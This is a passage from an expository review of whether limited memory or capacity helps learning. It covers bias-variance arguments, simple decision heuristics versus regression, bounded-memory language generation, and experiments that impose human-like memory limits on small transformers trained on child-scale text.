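If the argument is right, Griffiths's account needs adjusting but remains part of the explanation. An artificial network could escape the trade-off by running two copies of itself, one for each task. A brain can't copy its circuits, so having only one brain is part of the reason that sharing leads to interference. The argument is a bigger problem for the less-is-more hypothesis. Low capacity and good generalisation would go together because both result from shared representations, so shrinking a learner's memory would not necessarily improve its generalisation.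 In a network with a separate unit for every combination, it could reduce capacity without improving generalisation at all.

### When tasks compete for capacity

Griffiths has also studied when limited capacity forces a choice between tasks. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that can move left or right along a line. If both its rewards are to the right, it can collect them by always moving right, and needs no information about where it is. If there is one on each side, it has to know when to change direction, which takes one bit. An agent with less than one bit of capacity can move in only one direction, so it must give up one of the rewards.

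Turner and colleagues then placed an agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid, with a reward in one of two places. The agent could see where the reward was, but could use only a limited number of bits to decide how to move. They calculated the behaviour closest to ideal at each capacity. Tasks interfered most when they needed different actions in situations that a low-capacity agent had to treat as the same. The agent specialised only when one reward was easier to reach or appeared more often. If the two rewards were equally good and on opposite sides, it hedged by moving towards each half the time.

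Losing capacity reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. When the rewards were at the middle of opposite edges, one bit was nearly enough for perfect behaviour, but performance collapsed with less. When the rewards were in neighbouring corners, perfect behaviour required more information, but an agent with very little capacity did better than it did with opposite edges because the two routes had more in common.

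Turner and colleagues also proved that the agent's total loss of reward is at most

√D / (√2 (1 − γ)²),

where D is the smallest average mismatch with ideal behaviour that its capacity allows, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values later rewards. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most one point per move, no agent could lose more than 10 points, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.02.

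In Turner and colleagues' model, less capacity always takes the agent further from ideal behaviour. The same is true in their simpler example, in which a learner who can hold only two symbols in memory can't detect the repeating pattern in AABAAB, which requires three. But they gave their agent the ideal behaviour to approximate, so it never had to work out a rule from a few noisy examples. A limit could still help a learner who has to do that.

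## When ignoring information helps, and whether a limit is more than a prior

A learner that infers a rule from a few noisy examples can make errors because of bias or variance. Bias here is the gap between the truth and the learner's average answer across possible samples, which is narrower than inductive bias. Variance is how much its answers change from sample to sample. Using less information tends to increase bias and reduce variance, so it helps only when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

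### Splitting the error

Suppose a learner is estimating a true value μ, and let m be the average of its estimates over all the samples it might have received. For any one sample,

estimate − μ = (estimate − m) + (m − μ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross-term, 2(estimate − m)(m − μ). The cross-term averages out to zero over all samples, because the estimates are above m as much as they are below it. That leaves

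average squared error = (m − μ)² + average of (estimate − m)²,

which is the squared bias plus the variance. If the learner has to predict a new noisy reading rather than the true value, the noise in that reading adds a third part, which no method can remove.

Now let the true value be 1, and let the learner have n readings that scatter around it with a variance of 4. The average of the readings has a variance of 4/n. The learner multiplies this average by a weight c, so c = 1 means using the data fully and c = 0 means ignoring them and always answering 0. Its estimates average c, which makes the bias c − 1, and the variance is 4c²/n. Therefore

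error = 4c²/n + (1 − c)².

With two readings, using the data fully gives an error of 2 and ignoring them gives 1, so the learner does better by ignoring them. With four readings, the two methods have the same error. With 100 readings, using the data fully gives an error of 0.04, while ignoring them still gives 1.

The best soft weight, c = n/(n + 4), lies between the hard limit and full use, and gives a lower error than either at every sample size. For two readings it is 1/3, with an error of 0.67, and for 100 readings it is about 0.96, with an error of about 0.038. The hard limit gives a lower error than full use only when data are scarce.

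But the learner doesn't know the best weight, because it depends on the true value. If the true value were 3, a weight of 1/3 on two readings would give an error of 4.2, more than twice the error from using them fully. The learner could estimate the weight by putting the average of its readings into the formula in place of the true value. If the true value is 1 and the noise follows a bell curve, doing this with two readings gives an error of about 1.3, which is better than using the readings fully but worse than ignoring them. So a crude limit can beat a flexible method when there are too few data to tune the flexible one and the crude answer happens to be close to the truth.

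### One good reason against regression

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people's shortcuts work well for this kind of reason. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) object to the usual explanation that people accept less accurate answers to save effort. Resource-rational analysis also takes the effort of thinking into account. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that some shortcuts would give better answers even if thinking took no effort.

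Their main example is take-the-best, a precise version of one-reason decision-making. To judge which of two cities has more people, someone using it goes through the clues in order of reliability, stops at the first clue that only one city has, and chooses that city. A clue's reliability, or validity, is how often the city that had it was the larger one, among past pairs where only one city had it. If only one city has a top-division football team in 50 past pairs, and that city is the larger one in 40 of them, the validity is 0.8.

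Validities don't correct for overlap between clues. If cities with top football teams also tend to have universities, knowing that a city has a university adds less information than that clue's validity suggests. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every clue its own weight and corrects for overlap. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the methods' average performance on 20 real data sets.

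| Method | Clues used | Correct on data it had learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weighting | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old data best but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost four. Minimalist also stops at the first clue that separates the options, but takes the clues in random order. It used the least information and did worst, so a method that uses few clues also has to choose good ones.

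These contests were hard for regression. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, points out that one of them, on school drop-out rates, had 18 variables and only 57 schools, with half the data used for training. Regression had to estimate 18 weights from fewer than 30 schools, so we shouldn't expect it to predict well. Gigerenzer and Brighton agree that simple rules do best when data are few and noisy, and argue that people often have only such data.

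Take-the-best has also done well against more flexible methods. Nick Chater and colleagues compared it on the city problem with a neural network, two methods that rely on similar past cases, and a decision tree. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when trained on up to 40 per cent of the cities, but did worse than them with more. Brighton later noticed that the tests had included the training cities, which rewards memorising. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

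To find out why, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a variant that re-ranks the remaining clues after each choice, using only the pairs that earlier clues have not settled. The variant accounts for overlap between clues and fits past data better. But its later rankings depend on fewer pairs, so they change more from sample to sample. On the city problem, the variant did only about as well as the more complicated methods.

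The researchers then built two artificial worlds in which take-the-best had no bias. It beat the variant in one but lost in the other, where the clues were unrelated to each other. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both. Ignoring overlap is therefore an assumption about the world, and it can fail even when the simple rule can give the right answers.

A rule that can't represent the true pattern may also predict better than one that can. In another of their examples, the temperature in a fictional place follows a cubic curve over the year, and the learner has 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve can't match the true pattern, but it predicts better than a tenth-degree curve, which can match it but also fits the noise.

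### Heuristics as infinitely strong priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that such contests compare two extremes. Ordinary regression has no prior and trusts its data completely, while the heuristics disregard part of what the data show. Ridge regression covers the ground in between. It chooses the weights that minimise

squared error on the training data + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

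In the noisy-readings problem, ridge regression multiplies the average of the n readings by n/(n + θ). Setting θ to 0 uses the data fully, and an infinite θ ignores them. Setting θ to 4 gives the best weight at every sample size, because the formula already gives the data more weight as n grows. In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of a prior belief that the true value is close to 0.

Parpart and colleagues proved that such a prior leads to equal weighting as it becomes infinitely strong. Their model assumes that the learner already knows which way each clue points. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and the data have less influence on the differences between them, so their sizes become equal. The learner chooses whichever of two options has the larger total, so tiny equal weights lead to the same choices as equal weights of 1.

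Take-the-best comes from a second model, in which the prior suppresses only the corrections for overlap between clues. Without a prior, the model is ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, each clue's weight depends only on its own validity v and is proportional to 2v − 1, so a clue with a validity of 0.8 gets a weight proportional to 0.6, and a useless clue, with a validity of 0.5, gets zero. A learner that then follows only the clue with the most weight is using take-the-best.

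Parpart and colleagues tried a range of prior strengths on the same 20 datasets, training the first model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. Intermediate strengths did best on all 20 with both models. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training pairs but lost after 100, as expected from the noisy readings. When the researchers gave regression the direction of each clue, it did better than equal weighting, so much of equal weighting's earlier advantage may have come from regression getting the direction of some clues wrong.

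They conclude that "ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal" and extend this to the work of Newport and Elman. In their view, a limit can help only a learner that would otherwise use its information badly, which fits Rohde and Plaut's results.

Their simulations show that a good prior strength exists, but not that a learner could find it. They measured how well each strength performed on the test data, which a learner with ten examples can't do. The claim that more information always helps also assumes a correct prior. A learner with two readings who wrongly expected the true value to be close to 0 would have done better with no prior. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) describes a compromise that shrinks the weights towards a heuristic's answer instead of zero. This learner starts with a reasonable rule and departs from it as evidence builds up, but someone still has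 to choose how strongly to shrink the weights.

### What a limit adds to a prior

Replacing a limit with the matching prior would require more computation. Parpart and colleagues deliberately set aside how much computation an answer takes. They accept that a brain may be unable to carry out the intermediate calculations, and that heuristics may approximate them with less computation. They also suggest that people may instead do something close to the intermediate calculations and only appear to use heuristics. Take-the-best looks up about a third as many clues as regression when making a decision, but learning the order of the clues takes more work, because the learner has to check each one against past cases.

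A limit also needs no tuning. One investment rule divides money equally among the available funds and uses no past data. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study that compared it with 14 methods for finding the best mix, each using ten years of market data. Across seven investment problems, none of the 14 consistently earned better returns. Those methods were optimal only if their estimates were right, and ten years of data did not make the estimates accurate enough.

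A fixed limit has the drawback of staying in place when data become plentiful. A learner that always answers 0 still has an error of 1 after 100 readings, whereas the influence of a finite prior fades as readings come in. The limit on Elman's growing memory also loosened over time, but on a schedule set in advance.

Some limits don't work like priors. Suppose a learner has 100 readings but can remember only two. Even if it makes full use of those two, its error rises from 0.04 with all 100 readings to 2, because it has lost evidence without gaining a helpful preference. Take-the-best restricts the conclusions a learner can draw, but it uses all the past cases to rank its clues. A child with a small memory may experience both effects, considering fewer possible links between words and meanings but also losing some of what people say. Newport's hypothesis holds only if considering fewer links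 helps the child enough to outweigh the lost evidence, and we can't determine this from the bias-variance split.

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gives another reason to stop early: learners may not know how reliable their own evidence is. Each extra clue tells them something about the world but also commits them more firmly to a view of their own reliability, and Bogdan penalises this commitment. If learners think their reliability could be very far from what they expect, their best policy is to stop after a limited number of clues. Under a further condition, this policy makes the same choices as take-the-best. Because the theorem depends on the penalty, it doesn't refute the argument that free information can't hurt an ideal Bayesian.

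Bogdan also tested seven language models, asking them to reason at different lengths. On questions without a settled answer, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered scores by about 17 percentage points. Matched questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the more capable of the smaller models, uncertain in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. This result is only indirect evidence for the theory, because longer reasoning doesn't necessarily take in more clues.

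### Limited use of data as insurance

Another 2026 theory treats the cost of using data and the protection against being misled by them as the same quantity. In *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026), the measure of how much a learner uses its sample is I, the information that the sample gives about the learner's answer. A learner that ignores its data has an I of zero, while one that memorises them has a large I. A learner with limited resources minimises

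training loss + I/(βn),

where n is the number of examples and β sets how cheaply the learner can respond to them. The second term is a price for letting the data change the answer.

Ortega shows that this penalty equals the extra loss that an imaginary opponent could cause by making the learner's preferred answers worse, within a certain limit. Suppose the learner's training loss is 0.30 and the penalty is 0.05, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.35 against such an opponent. If the learner's sample made its answers look better than they are by 0.03 on average, its loss on new data will be 0.33, which is within the guarantee. If the sample made them look better by 0.10, the loss will be 0.40 and the guarantee fails.

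Using the data less therefore doesn't always make a learner generalise better. With two readings, raising c from 0 to 1/3 makes the estimate depend more on the sample but reduces the error from 1 to 0.67. Relying on the sample does harm when it leads to answers that look good only on that sample. Ortega's theory explains what a limit is for, but it can't be used to tell in advance whether the limit is tight enough. Checking the cover requires fresh data, which would show directly how well the learner generalises.

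### What a small memory loses in the worst case

When data are unlimited and free of noise, a limit has no variance to reduce, so the question is how much it impairs the learner. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a game about learning languages. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, and the learner has a list of possible languages. An opponent picks one and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. Nobody tells the learner which strings are wrong. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only new strings that belong to the language.

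Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner with perfect memory can always succeed. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a learner with no memory can too, if it is allowed to answer with a set of strings and the opponent doesn't repeat any string forever. When the list of languages is finite, the learner can find all the languages that contain the current string and answer with the strings those languages share.

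It pays for this in coverage. Suppose the list contains all whole numbers, the even numbers and the odd numbers, and the opponent has picked all whole numbers. When the learner sees 4, it can safely answer only with the even numbers, and when it sees 7, only with the odd ones. It is never wrong, but each answer covers half the language. For a list of k languages, the best coverage that any learner without memory can guarantee is

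1 / C(k − 1, ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives one half for three languages, a sixth for five and 1/252 for eleven.

Remembering a few well-chosen strings solves the problem. A learner that keeps the 4 can permanently rule out the odd numbers, so only one language is left when 7 arrives. In general, storing k − 2 chosen strings is enough for full coverage. Remembering the most recent strings gives no better guarantee than having no memory, however long the window is. Suppose 10, 100, 1,000 and so on belong to all three languages. The opponent can put enough of these numbers between the 4 and the 7 that the window never contains both.

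The result shows that a learner's choice of what to keep can matter more than how much it can hold. A learner that chooses which single sentence to keep may do better than one that automatically holds the last hundred. Memory decay in transformers also favours recent material, but the result doesn't show that this is harmful, because real speakers don't try to keep informative sentences apart, and both people and networks store lasting knowledge outside the window.

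Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, measured a learner's memory in bits. They studied languages over an alphabet of k letters that a simple machine with at most s internal states can recognise. A learner whose memory grows only as a power of s and k can still settle on a set that contains only valid strings, including every one longer than 2s − 2 letters. With ten states and two letters, any strings it misses are among the 524,287 strings of 18 letters or fewer. To miss far fewer, it would need memory that grows exponentially with s, and with that much it could identify the language exactly.

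In this setting, a learner with a small memory can learn the pattern that covers all the long strings, but not every short exception. This would be a serious loss in a human language, because people use short expressions most and many of them are irregular.

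## Tests of human-like memory limits in language models

Transformers are useful for testing the less-is-more hypothesis because an ordinary one has access to everything in its context window, so an experimenter can add a memory limit and compare performance. Since 2025 several groups have done this with networks trained on about as much language as a child hears. Many of the limited networks learned grammar better, but the gains are uneven and the results conflict on which limits help.

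### A child's ration of text

Most of these experiments use text from BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on about as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets caps of 10 million words for one track and 100 million for another, and adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. More than half of the English text that Thamma and Heilbron used was transcribed speech, and the rest included children's stories.

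The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences covering 12 areas of grammar. The sentences in each pair differ in one detail that makes one of them wrong, as in "the girls insulted themselves" and "the girls insulted herself". A network's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a score well below that means the network usually gives the wrong sentence the higher probability.

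Researchers also check whether a network's predictions match those of human readers. A word's surprisal is the network's loss on that word alone, measured in bits. People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. Researchers predict reading times from simpler facts, such as a word's length and how common it is, then add surprisal and calculate how much more probable the observed times become, reported as a difference in log-likelihood. A larger difference means that the network's surprisal values do more to improve the prediction of reading times.

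### A memory that fades

Thamma and Heilbron worked with a small transformer of six layers and 13.7 million parameters. After calculating the usual attention weights, the network multiplies the weight of each token by a retention value that depends on its distance d:

B(d) = 1 if d < E, and otherwise B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1)/(n − E))^(1/(eα)).

Here n is the length of the context window, E is the size of a buffer in which memory is perfect, α sets how steep the decay is, and e is about 2.718. In a window of 256 tokens, with a buffer of 10 and an α of 2, a token keeps 64 per cent of its weight at 10 places back, 44 per cent at 20 and 17 per cent at 100. The network can partly make up for the decay by giving an important distant word a higher match score, so the decay is mostly a soft bias.

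Without a buffer, the decay raised the average loss by about 0.007, and the networks' writing contained many spelling mistakes. The tokeniser splits many words into pieces, so memory that starts fading at once weakens the link between one piece of a word and the next. People remember the last moments of what they have heard almost intact, which gave Thamma and Heilbron a reason to add the buffer. With 5 tokens of perfect memory, the fading network's loss was 0.006 lower than the ordinary network's, and with 10 tokens (about seven words) it was 0.0135 lower. On 100 million words, the difference was 0.021. These losses use natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.021 reduces perplexity by about 2 per cent.

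Thamma and Heilbron trained ten pairs of networks matched in starting weights and text. The networks with fading memory scored 1.0 percentage point higher on BLiMP after 10 million words and 2.3 points higher after 100 million. Two ordinary networks with different random starting weights differ by about as much, but the result is still credible because fading memory was consistently better across the matched pairs. The improvement came from areas such as subject-verb agreement and the kinds of object a verb can take. Fading memory didn't help with irregular word forms, which have to be learned one by one, or with matching "this" and "these" to a noun, where the words are usually close enough together to fall within the buffer. No area got significantly worse.

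Because Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer after plain decay had failed, they could have chosen a design that worked by chance. They reduced this risk by testing 12 combinations of buffer size and decay strength in 120 training runs, and found that a buffer with sufficiently strong decay consistently helped. They also chose the design using the smaller body of text, then found a bigger gain on the larger one.

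They offer two explanations for the gains. Most grammatical links in a sentence are short, so a bias towards recent words saves the network from having to learn this. Fading memory might also force a learner to store something more abstract than the exact words, as some psychologists believe it does in children. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the first is simpler and is enough to account for the gains.

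### Cutting attention off

A stricter limit stops the network from attending to anything beyond a few tokens. Madhyastha and Adamcova (2026), in *Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity*, tried windows of 4, 5, 7 and 9 tokens, sizes that they took from psychologists' estimates of human short-term memory. They also tried a smoother version in which a token's influence is

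1 / (1 + e^(0.4(d − 12))),

where d counts the current token as 1. A token at d = 5 keeps 94 per cent of its influence, one at 12 keeps half, and one at 20 keeps 4 per cent. Their networks had the design of GPT-2's small version, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. They trained each kind three times, for five passes through the text, and averaged the scores.

| Attention | BLiMP after 10 million words | BLiMP after 100 million words |
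|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Window of 4 | 66.5% | 71.9% |
| Window of 5 | 67.6% | 72.3% |
| Window of 7 | 66.3% | 69.9% |
| Window of 9 | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Smooth cut-off | 64.0% | 71.9% |

With 10 million words, every window gained at least five points, far more than Thamma and Heilbron found. With 100 million words, the best window gained only 1.2 points, and the window of 7 did worse than ordinary attention. There is no obvious reason for 7 to do worse than both 5 and 9, so differences of about a point at this scale may be due to chance in training.

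A five-token window limits each layer separately, so information can travel further over several layers. In the first layer, a token receives information from the four tokens before it. In the second, each of those four already carries information from the four before it. After 12 layers, information can travel up to 48 tokens, which is longer than most sentences. It has to move in short steps, which may be why the narrow windows also helped with reflexive pronouns, whose antecedents can be several words away.

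Madhyastha and Adamcova also trained a simple program to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from a network's internal activity. It did better on networks with the five-token window than on those with ordinary attention, and the advantage was clearest for the links between a verb and its subject or object. It recovered structure about as well from layer 2 of the limited network as from layer 4 or 5 of the ordinary one. This fits the idea that the limit leads a network to represent grammar more explicitly, but it doesn't show that the network uses this structure to predict words.

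Very narrow attention windows can also hurt performance. Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, studied hybrid networks that combine a short attention window with separate long-term memory layers. If the window was too small, the networks did worse even on tasks that needed little context. Varying the window's size at random during training gave much better results than keeping it fixed, for both short and long contexts. This kept the networks from relying entirely on attention, but didn't permanently deprive them of useful information.

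### Training on shorter passages

Another way to limit context is to cut the training text into short passages. In *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 125 million parameters on 100 million words, in passages of 64 to 8,192 tokens. BLiMP scores were generally higher with shorter passages, which they took as direct support for Elman's idea of starting small.

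Networks that read short passages also had their weights updated far more often, because each update used 64 passages whatever their length. Ten passes through the text gave about 400,000 updates with 64-token passages and about 3,100 with 8,192-token ones. Salhan and colleagues ran the whole comparison twice, first with the same learning rate for every network, and then with a learning rate raised in proportion to passage length. In the second version, each run began with a warm-up period in which the rate rose gradually from zero.

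| Passage length (tokens) | Updates (approximate) | BLiMP, same learning rate | BLiMP, learning rate raised with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 400,000 | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| 256 | 100,000 | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| 1,024 | 25,000 | 68.2% | 72.7% |
| 2,048 | 12,500 | 61.7% | 72.1% |
| 8,192 | 3,100 | 56.0% | 55.1% |

When the learning rate was the same for all passage lengths, scores fell steadily as passages got longer. When the rate increased with length, models trained on 2,048-token passages scored slightly higher than those trained on 64-token passages. Much of the apparent benefit of short contexts therefore came from making more updates, or larger ones. At 64 tokens, the fixed-rate and scaled-rate versions had the same final learning rate and differed only in the warm-up. Their scores were still five points apart, so a training setting can easily produce a difference as large as those that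 experimenters attribute to memory.

Salhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate passage length from the amount of text in each update. Scores for other abilities were also higher with longer passages. In one test, the model has to identify the noun that goes with an adjective, such as "availability" for "available", sometimes with invented words. The transformers scored about 50 per cent with passages of up to 2,048 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, they scored 90 per cent in one version and 66 per cent in the other. Psychologists since Newport have argued that a small memory helps children with this kind of word-building, so the result goes against their prediction. But scores that differ so much between versions are weak evidence either way.

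### A memory that grows during training

Fixed limits leave out the part of Newport's and Elman's accounts in which a child's memory grows. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, built this into a four-layer transformer. The network subtracts a penalty of m × d from the match score of a word d places back. This multiplies the word's share of attention by e^(−md), before the network rescales the shares to add up to one. The penalty shrinks with each pass through the text according to

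m_t = m₀ × rᵗ, with m₀ = 1 and r = 0.6.

At the start, m is 1 and a word five places back keeps less than 1 per cent of the weight it would otherwise have. After five of the ten passes, m is 0.08 and the word keeps 68 per cent. By the last pass, m is 0.01 and the word keeps 95 per cent.

Mita and colleagues trained networks on 5 million words that adults had spoken to children aged one to six. They tested them on Zorro, a set of sentence pairs like BLiMP's but with language suited to child-directed speech, and averaged the results of three runs. An ordinary transformer scored 56.5 per cent, one with a fixed penalty 56.8, and one with the shrinking penalty 62.2. A penalty that shrank by equal amounts each time did nearly as well, at 61.6. The pattern was similar for networks trained on half a million Wikipedia sentences, where the shrinking penalty raised the score from 54.7 to 59.1.

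The average combines large changes in both directions. On sentences that test the forms of pronouns, such as "he" and "him", the score rose from 70.8 to 95.2 per cent. On words like "ever", which usually need a negative context, it rose from 53.9 to 85.0. But it fell from 73.3 to 43.1 on ellipsis, where the listener has to fill in a missing word, as in "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more". Mita and colleagues suggest that ellipsis requires a large memory from the beginning.

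Accuracy on subject–verb agreement stayed at chance, at 49.7 per cent without the limit and 50.0 with it, as did accuracy on agreement between determiners and nouns. Newport's hypothesis is largely about how children find the meaningful parts of words, and in English both kinds of agreement depend on word endings. A network that can't distinguish "the lie on the foot is flat" from "the lies on the foot is flat" also hasn't learned some of the most basic grammar of English, so a gain in its average score is weak evidence of how a competent learner would respond to the same limit.

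To test whether the growth in memory mattered, Mita and colleagues reversed the schedule, so that the penalty started near zero and rose to 1. This network scored 56.5 per cent, the same as the ordinary one, and matched it to within 0.2 points in all 13 areas of grammar. The result supports the claim that the direction of change matters, but the match is surprisingly close, because by the end of training the reversed network should have been almost unable to use a word five places back. Perhaps what a network learns in its first few passes determines nearly everything, as Elman's account would suggest, or perhaps the late penalty had little effect for some technical reason.

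The gain also did not carry over when Bu and colleagues tried a similar shrinking penalty in August 2026. They trained transformers with two and four layers on BabyLM text, three times each, and found no improvement on BLiMP over a fixed penalty. They suggest that the difference in training data may explain this. Bu and colleagues also gave each attention head (one of several sets of lookups that a layer makes side by side) its own penalty and shrank them all together, whereas Mita and colleagues describe a single penalty. Chance may also explain the different results, since each experiment had only three runs. Mita and colleagues' statistical tests compared how many sentence pairs the networks got right, which shows little about whether three more networks would do the same.

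Bu and colleagues did find one growing memory that helped. They used the Forgetting Transformer, an existing design in which how much the network forgets an earlier word depends on the words since then rather than on distance. The network calculates a number f between 0 and 1 for each word, and multiplies the weight of an earlier word by the f of every word since, again before rescaling the weights. Three words with an f of 0.9 reduce the weight to 73 per cent, but one word with an f of 0.1 reduces it to 10 per cent. When Bu and colleagues weakened this forgetting over ten passes, the network improved steadily. From the fourth pass onwards, its average BLiMP score was above the final score of every network with a fixed design.

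This is the best support so far for a growing memory in a transformer, but the limit is unusual because the network learns how to calculate f. If forgetting never helped, the network could learn to keep f close to 1 and remember everything, so its forgetting is closer to something learned from data than to an imposed limit. Children don't seem able to remove their memory limits in this way. The design also appeared to help without any schedule. In a follow-up with one run of each network, a Forgetting Transformer with fixed settings scored about 63 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 55 per cent for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

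### Whether networks lose the ability to learn

Newport proposed the less-is-more hypothesis partly to explain why people who start a language late usually learn it less well. Alternatively, learning itself may make a learner rigid. Elman's small networks became rigid because their units grew less sensitive to errors as training went on. If this happened to every successful learner, starting late would be a disadvantage regardless of any changes in memory.

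In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn a second language less well if they start it later. They trained two models, of 125 and 137 million parameters, on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models learned both languages together, while others made six passes through the first language before seeing any English. People who start English later usually end up weaker in it, but the models that did so learned it as well as those trained on both languages from the start, or slightly better. Delaying English until after 48 passes didn't change this result.

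The networks also differed from people in what they forgot. An adult who moves abroad seldom loses their first language completely. When the networks stopped receiving their first language, they soon lost almost all of it. Constantinescu and colleagues could produce a more human pattern by making the weights harder to change once the first language was in place. They trained the network to minimise

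loss on the second language + λ × (penalty for changing weights that mattered for the first language).

With a larger λ, the network retained more of the first language but learned the second less well. No value of λ kept the first language intact while letting the network learn the second well.

This result refutes the strong claim that any successful learner must become rigid with experience. It is also indirect evidence about starting small, because Elman thought such rigidity was part of why early learning had lasting effects. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that modern networks are large enough to avoid the problem, unlike the tiny networks of the 1990s. If so, a large transformer has less need of an early memory limit, since it can still revise what it learned badly at first. But the experiment doesn't show what causes the human pattern, which could come from a fixed biological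 change or from a kind of learning that differs from transformer training.

### Whether the benefit shrinks as data grow

Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit of memory limits to fade when networks train on billions or trillions of tokens, because a network can learn from that much text that nearby words matter most. Madhyastha and Adamcova's results seem to fit this, since the gain from a five-token window fell from 6.7 points with 10 million words to 1.2 with 100 million. But Thamma and Heilbron's gains on BLiMP grew over the same range, from 1.0 point to 2.3.

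Differences in training time may explain why the experiments disagree. Madhyastha and Adamcova trained every network for five passes through its text, so those given 10 million words had about a tenth as many updates as those given 100 million. A helpful bias could look more valuable in a short training run because the ordinary network hasn't had time to learn the same thing. Thamma and Heilbron used 44,000 updates for both amounts of text, or about 200 passes through the smaller one and 20 through the larger, and the advantage didn't shrink with more text. The larger advantage that Madhyastha and Adamcova found with less text may therefore have come partly from shorter training. Network size could matter too, since Madhyastha and Adamcova's was about nine times larger.

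Bu and colleagues trained networks on up to 2 billion tokens, but at that size they mainly compared reading times, and their averages for growing memories cover only the networks trained on 10 and 100 million tokens. Even 2 billion is a tiny fraction of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used. The benefit may well disappear at full scale, but these experiments cover too narrow a range of training sizes to show where.

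Developers of the largest models have a different reason to shorten attention, since long windows require a lot of computation. A fading memory that did not reduce accuracy would be useful to them even if it did not help the network learn. Evidence for that use has to come from large models and from tasks that depend on distant text. Thamma and Heilbron warn that their gains may be specific to a corpus made mostly of speech and simple stories, and that novels, academic papers and computer code might give different results.

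### Better learners and human readers

Thamma and Heilbron's fading networks had lower loss and better grammar than ordinary ones but predicted human reading times worse. One might have expected human-like limits that improve learning to make a network read more like a person too. On stories that 181 people had read word by word at their own pace, the log-likelihood fell by 176 for networks trained on 10 million words and by 98 for those trained on 100 million. It also fell by 17 and 18, respectively, on newspaper articles where researchers had tracked readers' eyes.

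Other researchers had noticed that the best language models fit reading times worse than weaker ones, and had proposed two explanations. One is that the mismatch appears only after training on about 2 billion tokens, far more than people read, but Thamma and Heilbron trained their networks on far fewer. The other is that large models memorise rare words and names, so they assign them higher probabilities than people do and underestimate how long readers spend on them. The networks with fading memory did fit worse mainly on rare words, but they didn't underestimate reading times for them. Neither explanation accounts for the result, and Thamma and Heilbron don't offer another.

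Madhyastha and Adamcova's results point the other way for networks trained on 10 million words. Those with windows of 7 and 9 tokens fitted a mixture of reading times and brain recordings nearly twice as well as the ordinary network. At 100 million words this advantage mostly disappeared, and every network fitted the human data less well than its 10-million-word counterpart, despite having better grammar.

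Bu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with five kinds of attention, three amounts of text, two sizes of network and six collections of reading times. No limit on attention fitted reading times significantly better than ordinary attention in any setting. Networks that could attend only to the last 2, 3 or 5 tokens in each layer fitted significantly worse in every setting. These networks had two or four layers, so even the widest window could carry information over only 8 or 16 tokens. This is a much stricter limit than the nine-token window in Madhyastha and Adamcova's deeper network, which could carry information over up to 96 tokens.

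Designs in which intervening words cause forgetting ranked first in five of Bu and colleagues' six settings, though not by a significant margin. This agrees with a theory in psychology that people lose track of a word mainly because similar words interfere with it, not because time passes. Across all the networks with fixed designs, those that predicted text better (had lower perplexity) also fitted readers better, with a correlation of −0.92 between perplexity and fit. Thamma and Heilbron found the opposite pattern within their pairs of networks. The two results are compatible, because a strong trend across networks of very different quality can have exceptions among networks whose perplexity differs by one or two per cent.

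Some studies that report more human-like reading limited the network only after training it. De Varda and Marelli, for example, gave a fully trained GPT-2 a preference for recent words and chose the strength that best matched reading times. The match improved, but the limit couldn't have affected what the network learned. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) favours models that resemble n-grams, which predict each word from the few before it. A network can come to resemble an n-gram without any restriction on its memory, so its fit to reading times also doesn't show whether a restriction would have helped it learn.

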